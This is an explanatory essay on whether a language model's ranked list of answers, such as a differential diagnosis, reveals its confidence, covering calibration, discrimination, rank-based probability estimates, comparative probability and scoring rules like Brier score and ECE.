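# Whether a ranked list of answers shows how confident a model is

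## Ranked answers, confidence and calibration

A ranked list gives several candidate answers to one question, with the best guess first. Doctors use ranked lists of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, called differential diagnoses. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, also write them. Suppose a clinician asks a model for the likely diagnosis of a 58-year-old who became short of breath, with sharp chest pain, two days after a long flight. The model lists pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung), heart attack, pneumonia and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), in that order. The clinician can infer from the order that the model considers a clot more likely than a heart attack, but not how much more likely, as two invented sets of probabilities show.

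| Answer | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 94% | 27% |
| Heart attack | 3% | 25% |
| Pneumonia | 1% | 20% |
| Pericarditis | 1% | 13% |
| Anything else | 1% | 15% |

Each column is an answer distribution, meaning the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers to one question. Both columns produce the same list. The probability gap is the difference in probability between two answers in the list, usually the first and second. It is 91 points in case A and 2 points in case B. The bottom row is the missing mass, the probability that the correct answer is not on the list. When the model prints only the four names, the reader sees neither the gap nor the missing mass.

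The problem has a clear statement in recent work on medicine. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, studied how to make medical reasoning models (language models that write out a chain of reasoning before a medical answer) produce ranked lists. Their case for lists is that a single answer invites over-reliance. They point to a randomized study of 2023 by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians who saw an incorrect diagnosis of pneumonia became more likely to adopt it. A list at least puts the alternatives in view. But in their limitations Taveekitworachai and colleagues concede that ranked lists "do not reflect differences in probability magnitude". Their example is a first answer at 50% with the rest trailing far behind, and they call capturing such disparities an open challenge. (That is the version of September 2025; the authors revised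 the paper in January 2026 under a new title, *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models*.)

The usual tests of such lists do little to expose the problem. According to *H-DDx* (2025), a proposal for grading differential diagnoses, most earlier evaluations rely on top-k accuracy, which only checks whether the right diagnosis is among the first k answers. Cases A and B would get the same mark under that measure.

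Whether a correctly ordered list also needs accurate probabilities depends on how the list is used. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a diagnostic agent that asks follow-up questions and sorts its candidate diagnoses by a confidence score. The paper reports that these scores need only rank the candidates meaningfully and do not have to be accurate probabilities. That seems plausible for a program that will next ask another question, but much less plausible for a person deciding whether to treat. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a contrary example, in which a cancer probability of 0.91 calls for a different action from one of 0.54, although cancer is the top prediction both times.

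### Where a model's probabilities come from

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a sampling procedure picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \prod_t p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{question, earlier tokens})$$

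The model has a probability distribution over strings of text, but a single diagnosis can be written as many different strings. "Pulmonary embolism", "PE" and "a clot in the lung" are one diagnosis, and its probability is the sum over all the ways of writing it. Nobody can list them all, so researchers estimate the sum. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) samples about ten answers to the same question and uses a second model to group those that mean the same. In the simplest version, each group's probability is its share of the sample, so if seven of ten answers mean a clot in the lung, that diagnosis gets 70%. For diagnosis, *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) instead starts from a fixed list of candidates, scores each one by the probabilities of its tokens, and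 rescales the scores to add up to 1. The probability gap, which that paper calls the probability margin, is the difference between the two largest probabilities.

Rescaling the probabilities of the four named diagnoses in case B raises 27% to about 32% and hides the missing 15%.

When a model reasons before answering, it computes its answer probabilities after its own reasoning text. Once that text concludes that the answer is a clot, the next few tokens may be nearly certain. Much of the uncertainty is then about whether a second run would reach a different answer, which a single run does not show.

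A ranked list differs from this distribution. The model generates the list as text, token by token, and nothing in that process forces the order of the items to match how often the model would give each one if asked repeatedly for a single answer. A stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence, is also generated text, either a number or a phrase. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model writes a reasoning trace, then an answer, then a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. The digits of that number, like any other tokens, depend on all the text before them.

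There is good reason not to treat those digits as a readout of the answer distribution. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the confidence models state in an answer when it comes from the model and when it comes from the user. For one cluster of wrong answers, stated confidence was close to 0 when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it came from the model, although the correct answer was the same in both cases. Stated confidences in four mutually exclusive options also need not add up to 100%, and the paper uses their total as a check.

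Confidence generally means the probability, stated or inferred, that a given answer is correct. It is easy to confuse with the repeat rate, which is how often the model would give that answer if asked many times. A model might answer "pulmonary embolism" in 94 runs out of 100 and still be wrong in a third of such cases. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that a model's expressions of doubt should track the repeat rate, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer again. The repeat rate is useful to know, and it is easier for a model to report accurately than whether the answer is true. But a clinician mostly wants to know how much likelier a pulmonary embolism is than a heart attack, and the repeat rate is a guide to that only to the extent that it matches how often the model is correct.

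Much of what a model's lists look like comes from how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, the model answers practice questions and a rule assigns each answer a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights so that highly rewarded answers become more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, the rule checks the answer against a known solution and rewards only correct answers. The rule can also score a list. For instance, one of the rewards in the ranked-list study is larger when the correct answer is ranked higher. If the patient does have a clot, a rule of this kind gives the same reward in case A as in case B, because the reward depends only on the list.

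### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model does attach a probability to its answers. There are two quite different ways for the numbers to be good.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives 70% confidence to each of 100 answers. If about 70 of them are right, the model is calibrated at that level; if only 50 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, because a single diagnosis given 70% is either right or wrong, and neither outcome can show that the 70% was mistaken. Calibration also requires a number to compare with a frequency. Taveekitworachai and colleagues describe the average position of the correct answer in a list as reflecting confidence calibration, but it cannot do so in the sense used here because a position is not a probability.

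Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the exact confidence values. If two correct answers have confidences of 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 70% and 30%, the correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairings of a correct answer with a wrong one (the exception is 60% against 70%). This share, 0.75, is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect score is 1, and assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average.

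A model can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because it gives correct and wrong answers the same confidence. Lamb and colleagues imagine two answers, a wrong one with 90% confidence and a correct one with 99%. Discrimination is perfect because the correct answer ranks higher, but calibration is poor because the average confidence is 94.5% and only half of the answers are right.

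The second fault is easier to fix. Someone with a record of the model's past answers can replace each confidence with the fraction of answers at that confidence that were correct. If every past answer at 0.9 was wrong, 0.9 becomes 0. This method doesn't help a model that gives 60% to everything.

A similar contrast appears in real measurements. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that models state, the agreement among their repeated answers, and a signal from their internal states. The average distance between confidence and accuracy was 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037 respectively. The differences between these figures were too small to distinguish from zero, so the methods would look equivalent on calibration alone. But agreement among repeated answers had more than double the resolution of stated confidence.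 Resolution is closely related to discrimination and measures how much accuracy varies between answers with different confidences. The calibration comparison is loose because the three figures come from partly different sets of questions.

Weak discrimination also means that a model has to withhold many correct answers to reduce its errors. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulate a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that errs on 25% of questions. To bring its errors down to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still has to withhold about 28% of them.

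Researchers often measure calibration and discrimination using one answer per question, across many questions. A confidence score can do well on such a test by tracking how hard each question is. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulation in which an estimator that predicts only question difficulty, and ignores the answer, can perform well on both measures. On the clinician's list, that estimator would give the same number to the clot, the heart attack, the pneumonia and the pericarditis. A good score on single answers is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence can show how much more likely its first answer is to be right than its second.

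### Three questions to keep apart

In any list whose order follows the answer distribution, each answer is at least as probable as the next. Cases A and B both satisfy this condition, so the order alone cannot distinguish them, however good the model is. A model could, though, add something to the order, such as a number beside each answer.

Only experiments can show what models' lists convey in practice, because a model may write an order that departs from its own answer distribution, or add numbers that are wrong. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a test of diagnosis for models that read both images and text, asks for four diagnoses with probabilities that sum to 1. The average probability is therefore always 25%, and models can't reserve any probability for diagnoses they didn't list. Two of Google's models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the best scores for placing their probability on acceptable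 diagnoses, at 0.531 and 0.504. Several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and several models adapted to medicine scored below zero. Even when these weaker models listed a plausible diagnosis, they often spread their probability badly over the alternatives, so asking for probabilities evidently does not guarantee good ones.

A clinician who sees a ranked list of four diagnoses without probabilities may assume that the first is far more likely than the rest, or may treat all four as live possibilities. Neither the arithmetic nor the model's accuracy determines which reading the clinician chooses. Adding probabilities to the list also raises the question of how readers will interpret them. *Aletheia* (2026), which describes a diagnostic aid for clinics with few resources, reports an average gap of 0.275 between its model's probabilities and its accuracy, with the worst calibration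 on the most critical conditions. It rejects probability as the system's main signal because a probability printed next to a diagnosis "will be read as a probability". The first stage of the system instead shows the clinician follow-up questions and marks the list of diagnoses as context that nobody should act on yet. This design rests on a judgement about readers that seems sensible, but finding out how people read such lists takes experiments with people.

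## What an order fixes about the probabilities and what it leaves open

Suppose a model's list follows its answer distribution, so that each answer is at least as probable as the next, and suppose that at most one answer can be right. Write $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_K$ for the probabilities of the $K$ answers on the list and $m$ for the missing mass. A reader of the bare list then has two facts:

$$p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots \ge p_K \ge 0, \qquad p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_K = 1 - m$$

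These do fix something. Each of the first $i$ answers has probability at least $p_i$, so together they have at least $i \times p_i$. Their total cannot exceed 1, and therefore

$$p_i \le \frac{1}{i}$$

The second answer can never be above 50%, the third never above 33% and the fourth never above 25%. There is also a floor under the first answer. It is at least as probable as the average answer on the list, so

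$$p_1 \ge \frac{1-m}{K}$$

If a ranked list of four answers includes every possible answer, the first has a probability of at least 25%. Any later answer could have a probability of zero, because a model that gives 100% to its first answer fits the same ranking. The gap between the first two answers can be anything from 0 to 100 percentage points.

The floor on the first answer's probability falls as the list gets longer. Taveekitworachai and colleagues found that models usually wrote between two and five items, which puts the floor between 50% and 20% if the list is complete. The exception was MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, whose lists averaged 95 items. For a list of that length, the floor is about 1%.

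All of this assumes that the list is complete, and the order gives no evidence that it is. As the total probability of the unlisted answers grows, the minimum probability of the first answer falls towards zero. Knowing that the model listed its most probable answers helps only a little. If there are $N$ possible answers and the model lists the $K$ most probable, the unlisted ones can still have a total probability of up to $1 - K/N$. For four diagnoses out of a hundred candidates, that is 96%.

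### One order, three decisions

The three distributions below have the same order and no missing mass.

| Distribution | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Gap | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.41 bits |
| Intermediate | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 1.78 bits |
| Flat | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 2.00 bits |

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

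$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 2 bits when four answers share it equally. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, which is about 1.3 for the peaked distribution, 3.4 for the intermediate one and 4.0 for the flat one.

A reader who knew the gap still couldn't work out the entropy. The intermediate distribution has a clear favourite with half the probability, but its entropy is close to the maximum because the other half is spread over three answers. A distribution of 0.65 and 0.35 over just two answers has the same gap of 0.30 but an entropy of only 0.93 bits.

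Do these differences matter to someone who has to act? Suppose the first answer is a clot and the clinician is considering a drug that helps patients who have one and harms patients who don't. Let $B$ be the benefit in the first case and $L$ the loss in the second. Treatment is worthwhile on average when $p_1 B$ is larger than $(1-p_1)L$, which rearranges to

$$p_1 > \frac{L}{B+L}$$

If the loss is two thirds of the benefit, the threshold is 40%. The clinician should treat in the peaked and intermediate cases but not in the flat one, even though the model printed the same four names each time. If the drug is more harmful and the threshold is 60%, only the peaked case justifies treatment.

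The order alone settles whether an answer clears some thresholds. If the list is complete, the first of four answers has a probability of at least 25%, so it always clears a threshold of 20%. The third has at most 33%, so it never clears 40%. The first and second answers could each fall on either side of 40%, and both would clear it if their probabilities were 45% and 42%. It is harder to tell whether an answer clears a threshold when the list may omit the right one. If the intermediate distribution describes only the listed answers, and there is a 30% chance that the right diagnosis is not among them, the first answer drops from 50% to 35%, which is too low to justify treatment.

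### Guessing the numbers from the ranks

A reader who has nothing but the order could still ask for a best guess. One natural approach is to treat every distribution that fits the order as equally likely and take the average. With two answers, the first could have anything from 50% to 100%, so its average is 75%, and the second gets 25%. Roszkowska (2013), in *Rank Ordering Criteria Weighting Methods*, works through this case and gives the general formula, the rank-order centroid:

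$$w_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=j}^{K}\frac{1}{k}$$

The formula is easier to understand geometrically. The distributions that fit an order of four answers form a solid with corners at (1, 0, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). These corners give the bounds above. The centroid, or centre of mass, is their average, so the first answer gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or 0.52, and the others get 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06.

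Decision analysts use the centroid to weight criteria. Someone choosing a car may be sure that safety matters more than price and price more than comfort, without being able to say by how much. The same arithmetic applies to probabilities because weights are also non-negative and sum to 1. In *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (1996), Barron and Barrett compared three formulas for turning a ranking into weights. All three did surprisingly well at identifying the best option, and the centroid was the most accurate. But this tested the choices that follow from the weights, and a choice can be right even when the weights are quite wrong.

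The centroid is a prior, meaning a belief held before looking at the particular case, and not a measure of the model's confidence. It gives the first answer 0.52 in all three of the distributions above, which is 42 points too low for the peaked one, 25 points too high for the flat one, and close for the intermediate one only by luck. The centroid assumes that all distributions that fit the order are equally likely. With four answers, fewer than one in a thousand of those distributions give the first answer 94% or more, and fewer than one in a thousand give it 27% or less. A reader who adopts the centroid therefore assumes, with no evidence about the model, that its probabilities are almost never sharply peaked or nearly flat.

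The centroid's estimate of the gap doesn't depend on the model either. It is always $1/K$, or 50 points for a list of two and 25 for a list of four. For a list of 95 answers, the centroid gives the first one about 5%. The length a model chooses might carry some information about its doubt, but the formula would give the same result if the user had asked for exactly 95 answers.

Other formulas turn the same order into different numbers. Roszkowska reviews several of them. The rank-sum method gives four answers 4, 3, 2 and 1 points and divides by the total. The reciprocal method does the same with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The rank-exponent method raises the rank-sum points to some power before dividing. For four answers, they give:

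| Formula | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Rank sum | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Reciprocal | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Rank exponent, power 2 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Rank exponent, power 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The clinician with the 40% threshold would treat under the centroid but not under the rank sum, which gives exactly 40%. Changing the exponent can give the first answer almost any probability the order allows, from 25% at power 0 to nearly 100% at high powers. Roszkowska suggests that the decision maker could set the exponent from the weight of the most important criterion. For a ranked list, that would mean setting it from the probability of the first answer, which is what the reader was trying to find.

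*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* tests eight methods against a large sample of weights that people had given. The centroid, which does well in simulations, did relatively poorly. On three of the four measures of fit, one of the best methods was to make each weight 0.716 times the one before. With four items this gives about 0.39, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.14, which is much flatter than the centroid. People's weights for criteria are not a model's probabilities for diagnoses, so there is no particular reason to use 0.716 here. Somebody could fit a similar ratio to a particular model, but they would need the model's probabilities to do it, and the result would still be one fixed set of numbers for every list of a given length.

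### When the order is enough

There are reasons to ask only for an order. Roszkowska argues that people, including experts, are usually more confident in their rankings than in their weights, and find rankings easier to agree on. Some decisions also require only the order.

The simplest case is choosing a single answer when all correct answers are equally valuable and all mistakes are equally bad. The first answer is then the best choice in all three distributions. Its chance of being right is 94%, 50% or 27%, depending on the distribution, but no other answer is more likely to be right.

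The order also shows how to check answers one at a time until one proves correct, provided each check takes the same effort. Going down the list minimizes the expected number of checks, which is 1.10 for the peaked distribution, 1.93 for the intermediate one and 2.43 for the flat one. Ruling out the first answer raises the probabilities of the others in proportion, so their order stays the same. Deciding when to stop depends on the probabilities themselves, because a check worth making for a 13% chance of success may not be worth making for a 1% chance.

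The probability ranking principle holds that a search engine should sort documents by their probability of being relevant to the user's request. If the principle is right, and a search engine has the correct order, its results are no worse when the probabilities themselves are wrong. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle can be justified under certain assumptions but is not valid where they fail. The main difficulty, in Robertson's analysis, is that the principle treats each document independently of the rest.

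The same difficulty can arise in diagnosis when one test bears on several answers, because the best first test then depends on sums of probabilities, which the order of single answers does not determine. The clinician's list is pulmonary embolism, heart attack, pneumonia and pericarditis. Suppose for simplicity that an electrocardiogram would settle both the second and fourth answers, heart attack and pericarditis. In the flat distribution, those two together have 49%, against 27% for pulmonary embolism, so the electrocardiogram is more likely to find the cause than a test for embolism. The embolism test is more likely to find it in the intermediate distribution, where the figures are 33% and 50%, and in the peaked one, where they are 4% and 94%.

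Unequal costs also break the rule. Suppose the clinician has reached a point in the search where the remaining probability is $r$, and is deciding whether to check answer $i$ or answer $j$ next. Their checks cost $c_i$ and $c_j$. Checking $i$ first has an expected cost of $r c_i + (r - p_i)c_j$ for the pair, and checking $j$ first has an expected cost of $r c_j + (r - p_j)c_i$. The first is smaller when

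$$\frac{p_i}{c_i} > \frac{p_j}{c_j}$$

so the clinician should sort the answers by probability divided by cost. With equal costs this is just the order of the list. But suppose the check for the first answer costs three units and each of the others costs one. The three distributions now call for three different sequences.

| Distribution | Best sequence of checks | Expected cost | Cost if checked in list order |
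|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | First, second, third, fourth | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| Intermediate | Second, third, first, fourth | 3.82 | 3.93 |
| Flat | Second, third, fourth, first | 3.05 | 4.43 |

Following the list's order is harmless in the peaked case, a small mistake in the intermediate case, and overspends by 45% in the flat case. The order would still be enough if the more likely answers were also cheaper to check. It fails when the most likely answer is expensive to check, and it is not unusual for the top answer to be a dangerous condition that requires an expensive scan. Unequal stakes also make the order insufficient. If missing a clot would be far worse than missing pericarditis, a clinician has to multiply each probability by what is at stake.

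### Comparisons between groups of answers

Ranking single answers is the simplest kind of comparison. Comparing one answer with several combined can put a numerical bound on its probability, even though the comparison contains no numbers. Suppose a model's output also rates A as more likely than B and C combined, and rules out a fourth answer. Then $p_A > p_B + p_C = 1 - p_A$, so A must be above 50%. If other answers are possible, the same result requires A to be rated more likely than all other answers combined, including unlisted ones.

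One question of this kind would distinguish the three distributions above. The first answer is more likely than the other three combined in the peaked case, less likely in the flat case, and equally likely in the intermediate case.

Mathematicians and philosophers study such judgements under the name of comparative probability. *Comparative Probabilities*, Konek's survey of the field, describes a game-show contestant who thinks a car is more likely to be behind door a than door b, and more likely behind b than c, but has no view on whether "b or c" is likelier than a. Someone reading a ranked list of three answers is in the same position. Konek explains that a set of probability functions can represent incomplete opinions like these. One event counts as at least as likely as another only if every function in the set agrees. By that standard, a bare list of four answers represents the whole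 solid of distributions that fit it, and the centroid is one point inside. Unlike the contestant, who has no further opinion to report, a model has an answer distribution that its list leaves out.

With four answers there are 25 possible comparisons between groups that don't overlap, and the order settles 19 of them. For instance, the first and third answers together are at least as likely as the second and fourth together. The order leaves six comparisons open: the first answer against each pair of the others, the first against all three others, the second against the third and fourth together, and the first and fourth together against the second and third together. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) covers comparisons of one possibility against a set of others, like five of these six, and the conditions under which some set of probabilities satisfies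 them.

A model's answers to all 25 questions would greatly narrow the possible probabilities, but they might still leave the gap between the first and second answers very uncertain. For example, the distribution (0.60, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08) agrees with the peaked distribution on all 25 comparisons, including the exact tie between the second answer and the last two together, yet its gap is 40 points rather than 91. Comparisons among the answers can show that the first is above 50%, but here they cannot show whether it is at 60% or 94%.

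A separate problem is that a set of comparisons may fit no probabilities at all. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed some conditions that sensible comparisons should meet. They should be complete and transitive, nothing should be less likely than an impossible event, a certain event should be likelier than an impossible one, and adding the same separate possibility to both sides should not change a comparison. He conjectured that any comparisons meeting these conditions would match some set of probabilities. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved him wrong in 1959 with an example that has five possibilities. Konek sets it out as follows:

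- d is likelier than a or c
- b or c is likelier than a or d
- a or e is likelier than c or d

If probabilities exist, each line is an inequality. Adding the three inequalities and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives $p_b + p_e > p_a + p_c + p_d$. But de Finetti's conditions don't require this, so Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg could add the opposite judgement, that "b or e" is no likelier than "a, c or d", and still meet all the conditions. No probabilities satisfy all four judgements.

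A stronger condition solves this problem, and Konek presents the logician Dana Scott's version of it. It applies to two lists of statements, paired one to one, that contain the same number of true statements whatever happens. Nobody can then consistently judge every statement in the first list at least as likely as its partner and at least one of them strictly likelier. The example above breaks this rule. Each possibility appears as often in its four favoured groups (d; b or c; a or e; a, c or d) as in the four groups paired with them, so the same number are true on each side in any outcome, but three of the judgements are strict.

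According to *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011), comparisons that meet de Finetti's conditions always match some probabilities when there are fewer than five possibilities, but may not when there are five or more. A match is therefore guaranteed for four diagnoses that cover every case, but not if "something else" has to be added as a fifth possibility.

Even comparisons that match some set of probabilities usually match many. If every comparison is strict, a small enough shift of probability from one answer to another reverses none of them. Only exact ties can fix the probabilities. The rank-sum values of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, for example, follow from three ties: the first answer equals the second and fourth together, the second equals the third and fourth together, and the first and fourth together equal the second and third together. *Unique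 subjective probability on finite sets* (1989) reports that only a small set of distributions can be fixed this way when there are few possibilities, though the number grows rapidly as possibilities are added. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the probabilities of a patient's four diagnoses matched one of these distributions.

The statistician Leonard Savage got around this by adding events from outside the problem. His condition requires, roughly, that if one event is less likely than another, the world can be split into pieces so small that adding any one of them to the less likely event still leaves it less likely than the other. A long run of coin flips provides such pieces. Ten flips of a fair coin can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences. If a model ranks a clot as more likely than getting one of 962 chosen sequences, but less likely than getting one of 963, its probability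 for a clot is between 93.9% and 94.1%. Repeatedly halving the range finds this interval in ten comparisons. Savage treated such judgements as preferences between bets, so each comparison is a choice between winning a prize if there is a clot and winning it if one of the chosen sequences comes up.

Suppes and Zanotti (1976), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence of a Unique Measure Strictly Agreeing*, reach exact probabilities without a coin by comparing expected counts. One of their examples is a travel agent who expects more of a group of people to holiday in Hawaii than in Acapulco, with no precise figure for either. They prove that a complete set of such comparisons, if it obeys five axioms, fixes exactly one set of probabilities, even when there are only finitely many possibilities. These comparisons fix more than a ranking does because they can count the same event several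 times. Suppose a clinic sees one group of patients like the one in the peaked case, and a second group 31 times as large. Under the model's answer distribution for that case, the expected number of clots in the first group is slightly larger than the expected number of heart attacks in the second, since 0.94 is larger than 31 × 0.03. If the second group is 32 times as large, the expected number of heart attacks is larger. Together, these comparisons place the ratio of the probability of a clot to that of a heart attack between 31 and 32, whereas the ranked list shows only that it is at least 1.

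## Measures that see the order and measures that see the gaps

For each of $n$ test questions, let $r_i$ be the position of the correct answer in the model's list. Top-$k$ accuracy is the share of questions for which $r_i$ is at most $k$. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, gives partial credit for lower positions:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct answer earns 1 in first place, 1/2 in second and 1/3 in third. A list that omits it earns 0.

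Both measures depend only on positions, so neither reflects the size of the gaps between probabilities. Suppose a function $g$ preserves order, meaning that $g(a) > g(b)$ exactly when $a > b$. Applying it to every probability in a list keeps each one in the same position, so every $r_i$ and both scores stay the same. Such a function can turn the peaked distribution above (0.94, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) into the flat one (0.27, 0.26, 0.24, 0.23).

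With $c^+$ and $c^-$ for the confidence of a randomly chosen correct and wrong answer, and ties counted as half, the AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^+ = c^-)$$

The function $g$ doesn't reverse any of these comparisons, so AUROC doesn't change either. *Pinocchio* (2026), which proposes a fast way to estimate the uncertainty of models whose internals are hidden, relies on this when it uses 0.5 as a fallback score in one of its comparisons. Any other value between the scores for "no" and "yes" would give the same AUROC.

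MRR scores each list separately, so $g$ could be a different function for every question, but AUROC usually compares answers to different questions, so $g$ has to be the same for all of them. If a model assigns its first answer 94% on easy questions and 27% on hard ones, its AUROC will be higher than that of a model that gives the same lists but assigns 50% every time. AUROC therefore reflects whether a model is more confident in the first answers that deserve it, but it would be exactly the same if the two figures were 51% and 50%.

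### Measures that use the numbers

Expected calibration error, or ECE, starts by sorting answers into bins by confidence. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ answers, with average confidence $\text{conf}_b$ and accuracy $\text{acc}_b$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the average of $(c_i - o_i)^2$, where $c_i$ is the confidence in an answer and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The log score, or log loss, is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Lower is better for both.

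The Brier and log scores are proper scoring rules, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. For the Brier score the proof is short. If an answer is correct with probability $p$ and the model states $q$, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the term before it reaches its minimum of zero when $q = p$. Squaring the error matters because the expected absolute error, $p + q(1-2p)$, is lowest at $q = 1$ for any $p$ above one half. Under that rule, a model with a 60% chance of being right would score best by claiming certainty. Developers can also use proper scoring rules as training rewards.

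The same algebra works for a whole list. With true probabilities $p_j$ and stated ones $q_j$, the squared errors summed over the answers have the expected value

$$\sum_j (q_j - p_j)^2 + \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

For the log score, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by $\sum_j p_j \ln(p_j/q_j)$. This excess is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

The identity splits the Brier score into two parts when it is applied to groups of answers with the same stated confidence. The first is the squared distance between confidence and accuracy. The second is $a(1-a)$ for a group with accuracy $a$, which is small when the group's answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) states that a lower Brier score indicates better calibration and refinement. A single Brier score does not show which of the two improved.

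ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and the model that Yona and colleagues describe, which assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, would get a perfect ECE of zero. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes a more serious problem for ranked lists. In its example, every first answer gets the model's overall accuracy as its probability, and the other answers get random smaller probabilities. ECE falls to zero and the first answers stay the same, but the gap between the first and second probabilities becomes random.

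Something similar happens with real models. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reports a classifier with an ECE of only 0.046 and an accuracy of 23.8%. After a change in how it computed its probabilities, accuracy rose by 9.2 points and the Brier score improved from 0.884 to 0.841, yet ECE rose to 0.124. (Those Brier scores are sums over all the possible answers, which can reach 2. Scores for a single confidence cannot exceed 1, and papers use both versions.)

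### Two models with the same lists

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions with identical ranked lists of three answers. The correct answer is first for 50 questions, second for 30 and third for 20. Model X always assigns confidences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to its three answers, in that order, and model Y always assigns 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
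| Top-2 accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MRR | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| AUROC over all 300 answers | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| ECE of first answers | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Brier score summed over answers | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Log loss | 1.03 | 1.59 |

The MRR is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$. Model X's Brier score is 0.38 when its first answer is right, 0.78 when the second is and 0.98 when the third is, for an average of 0.62 over the 100 questions. Model Y's scores in the same cases are 0.02, 1.66 and 1.78. Y does far better than X on the 50 questions it gets right, but loses more than it gains on the other 50. Its average is higher than X's by the excess in the formula above, $0.4^2 + 0.22^2 + 0.18^2 = 0.24$.

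A model that gave each answer a probability of one third would have a Brier score of 0.67 and a log loss of 1.10. Model Y does worse on both measures, even though it puts the answers in the right order and equal probabilities don't rank them. A reader who needs probabilities would therefore be better off treating the three answers as equally likely than using model Y's numbers.

### Testing the gap itself

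None of these figures is a direct measure of the gap, but nothing prevents one. Put the questions into groups by the stated difference between the first and second answers, $q_1 - q_2$. In each group, subtract the share of questions where the second answer is right from the share where the first is right, and compare the result with the average stated gap. An overall error is then

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\Bigl|\,(\text{first right} - \text{second right})_b - (\text{average stated gap})_b\Bigr|$$

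Model X's stated confidence is 20 points higher for its first answer than for its second, and the first answer is right 20 points more often. For Model Y, the stated gap is 82 points, but the difference in accuracy is still 20 points.

The test needs many questions. When the two answers are right 50% and 30% of the time, the difference measured on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 17 points. That is precise enough to show that model Y fails the test, but narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 1,200 questions in each group.

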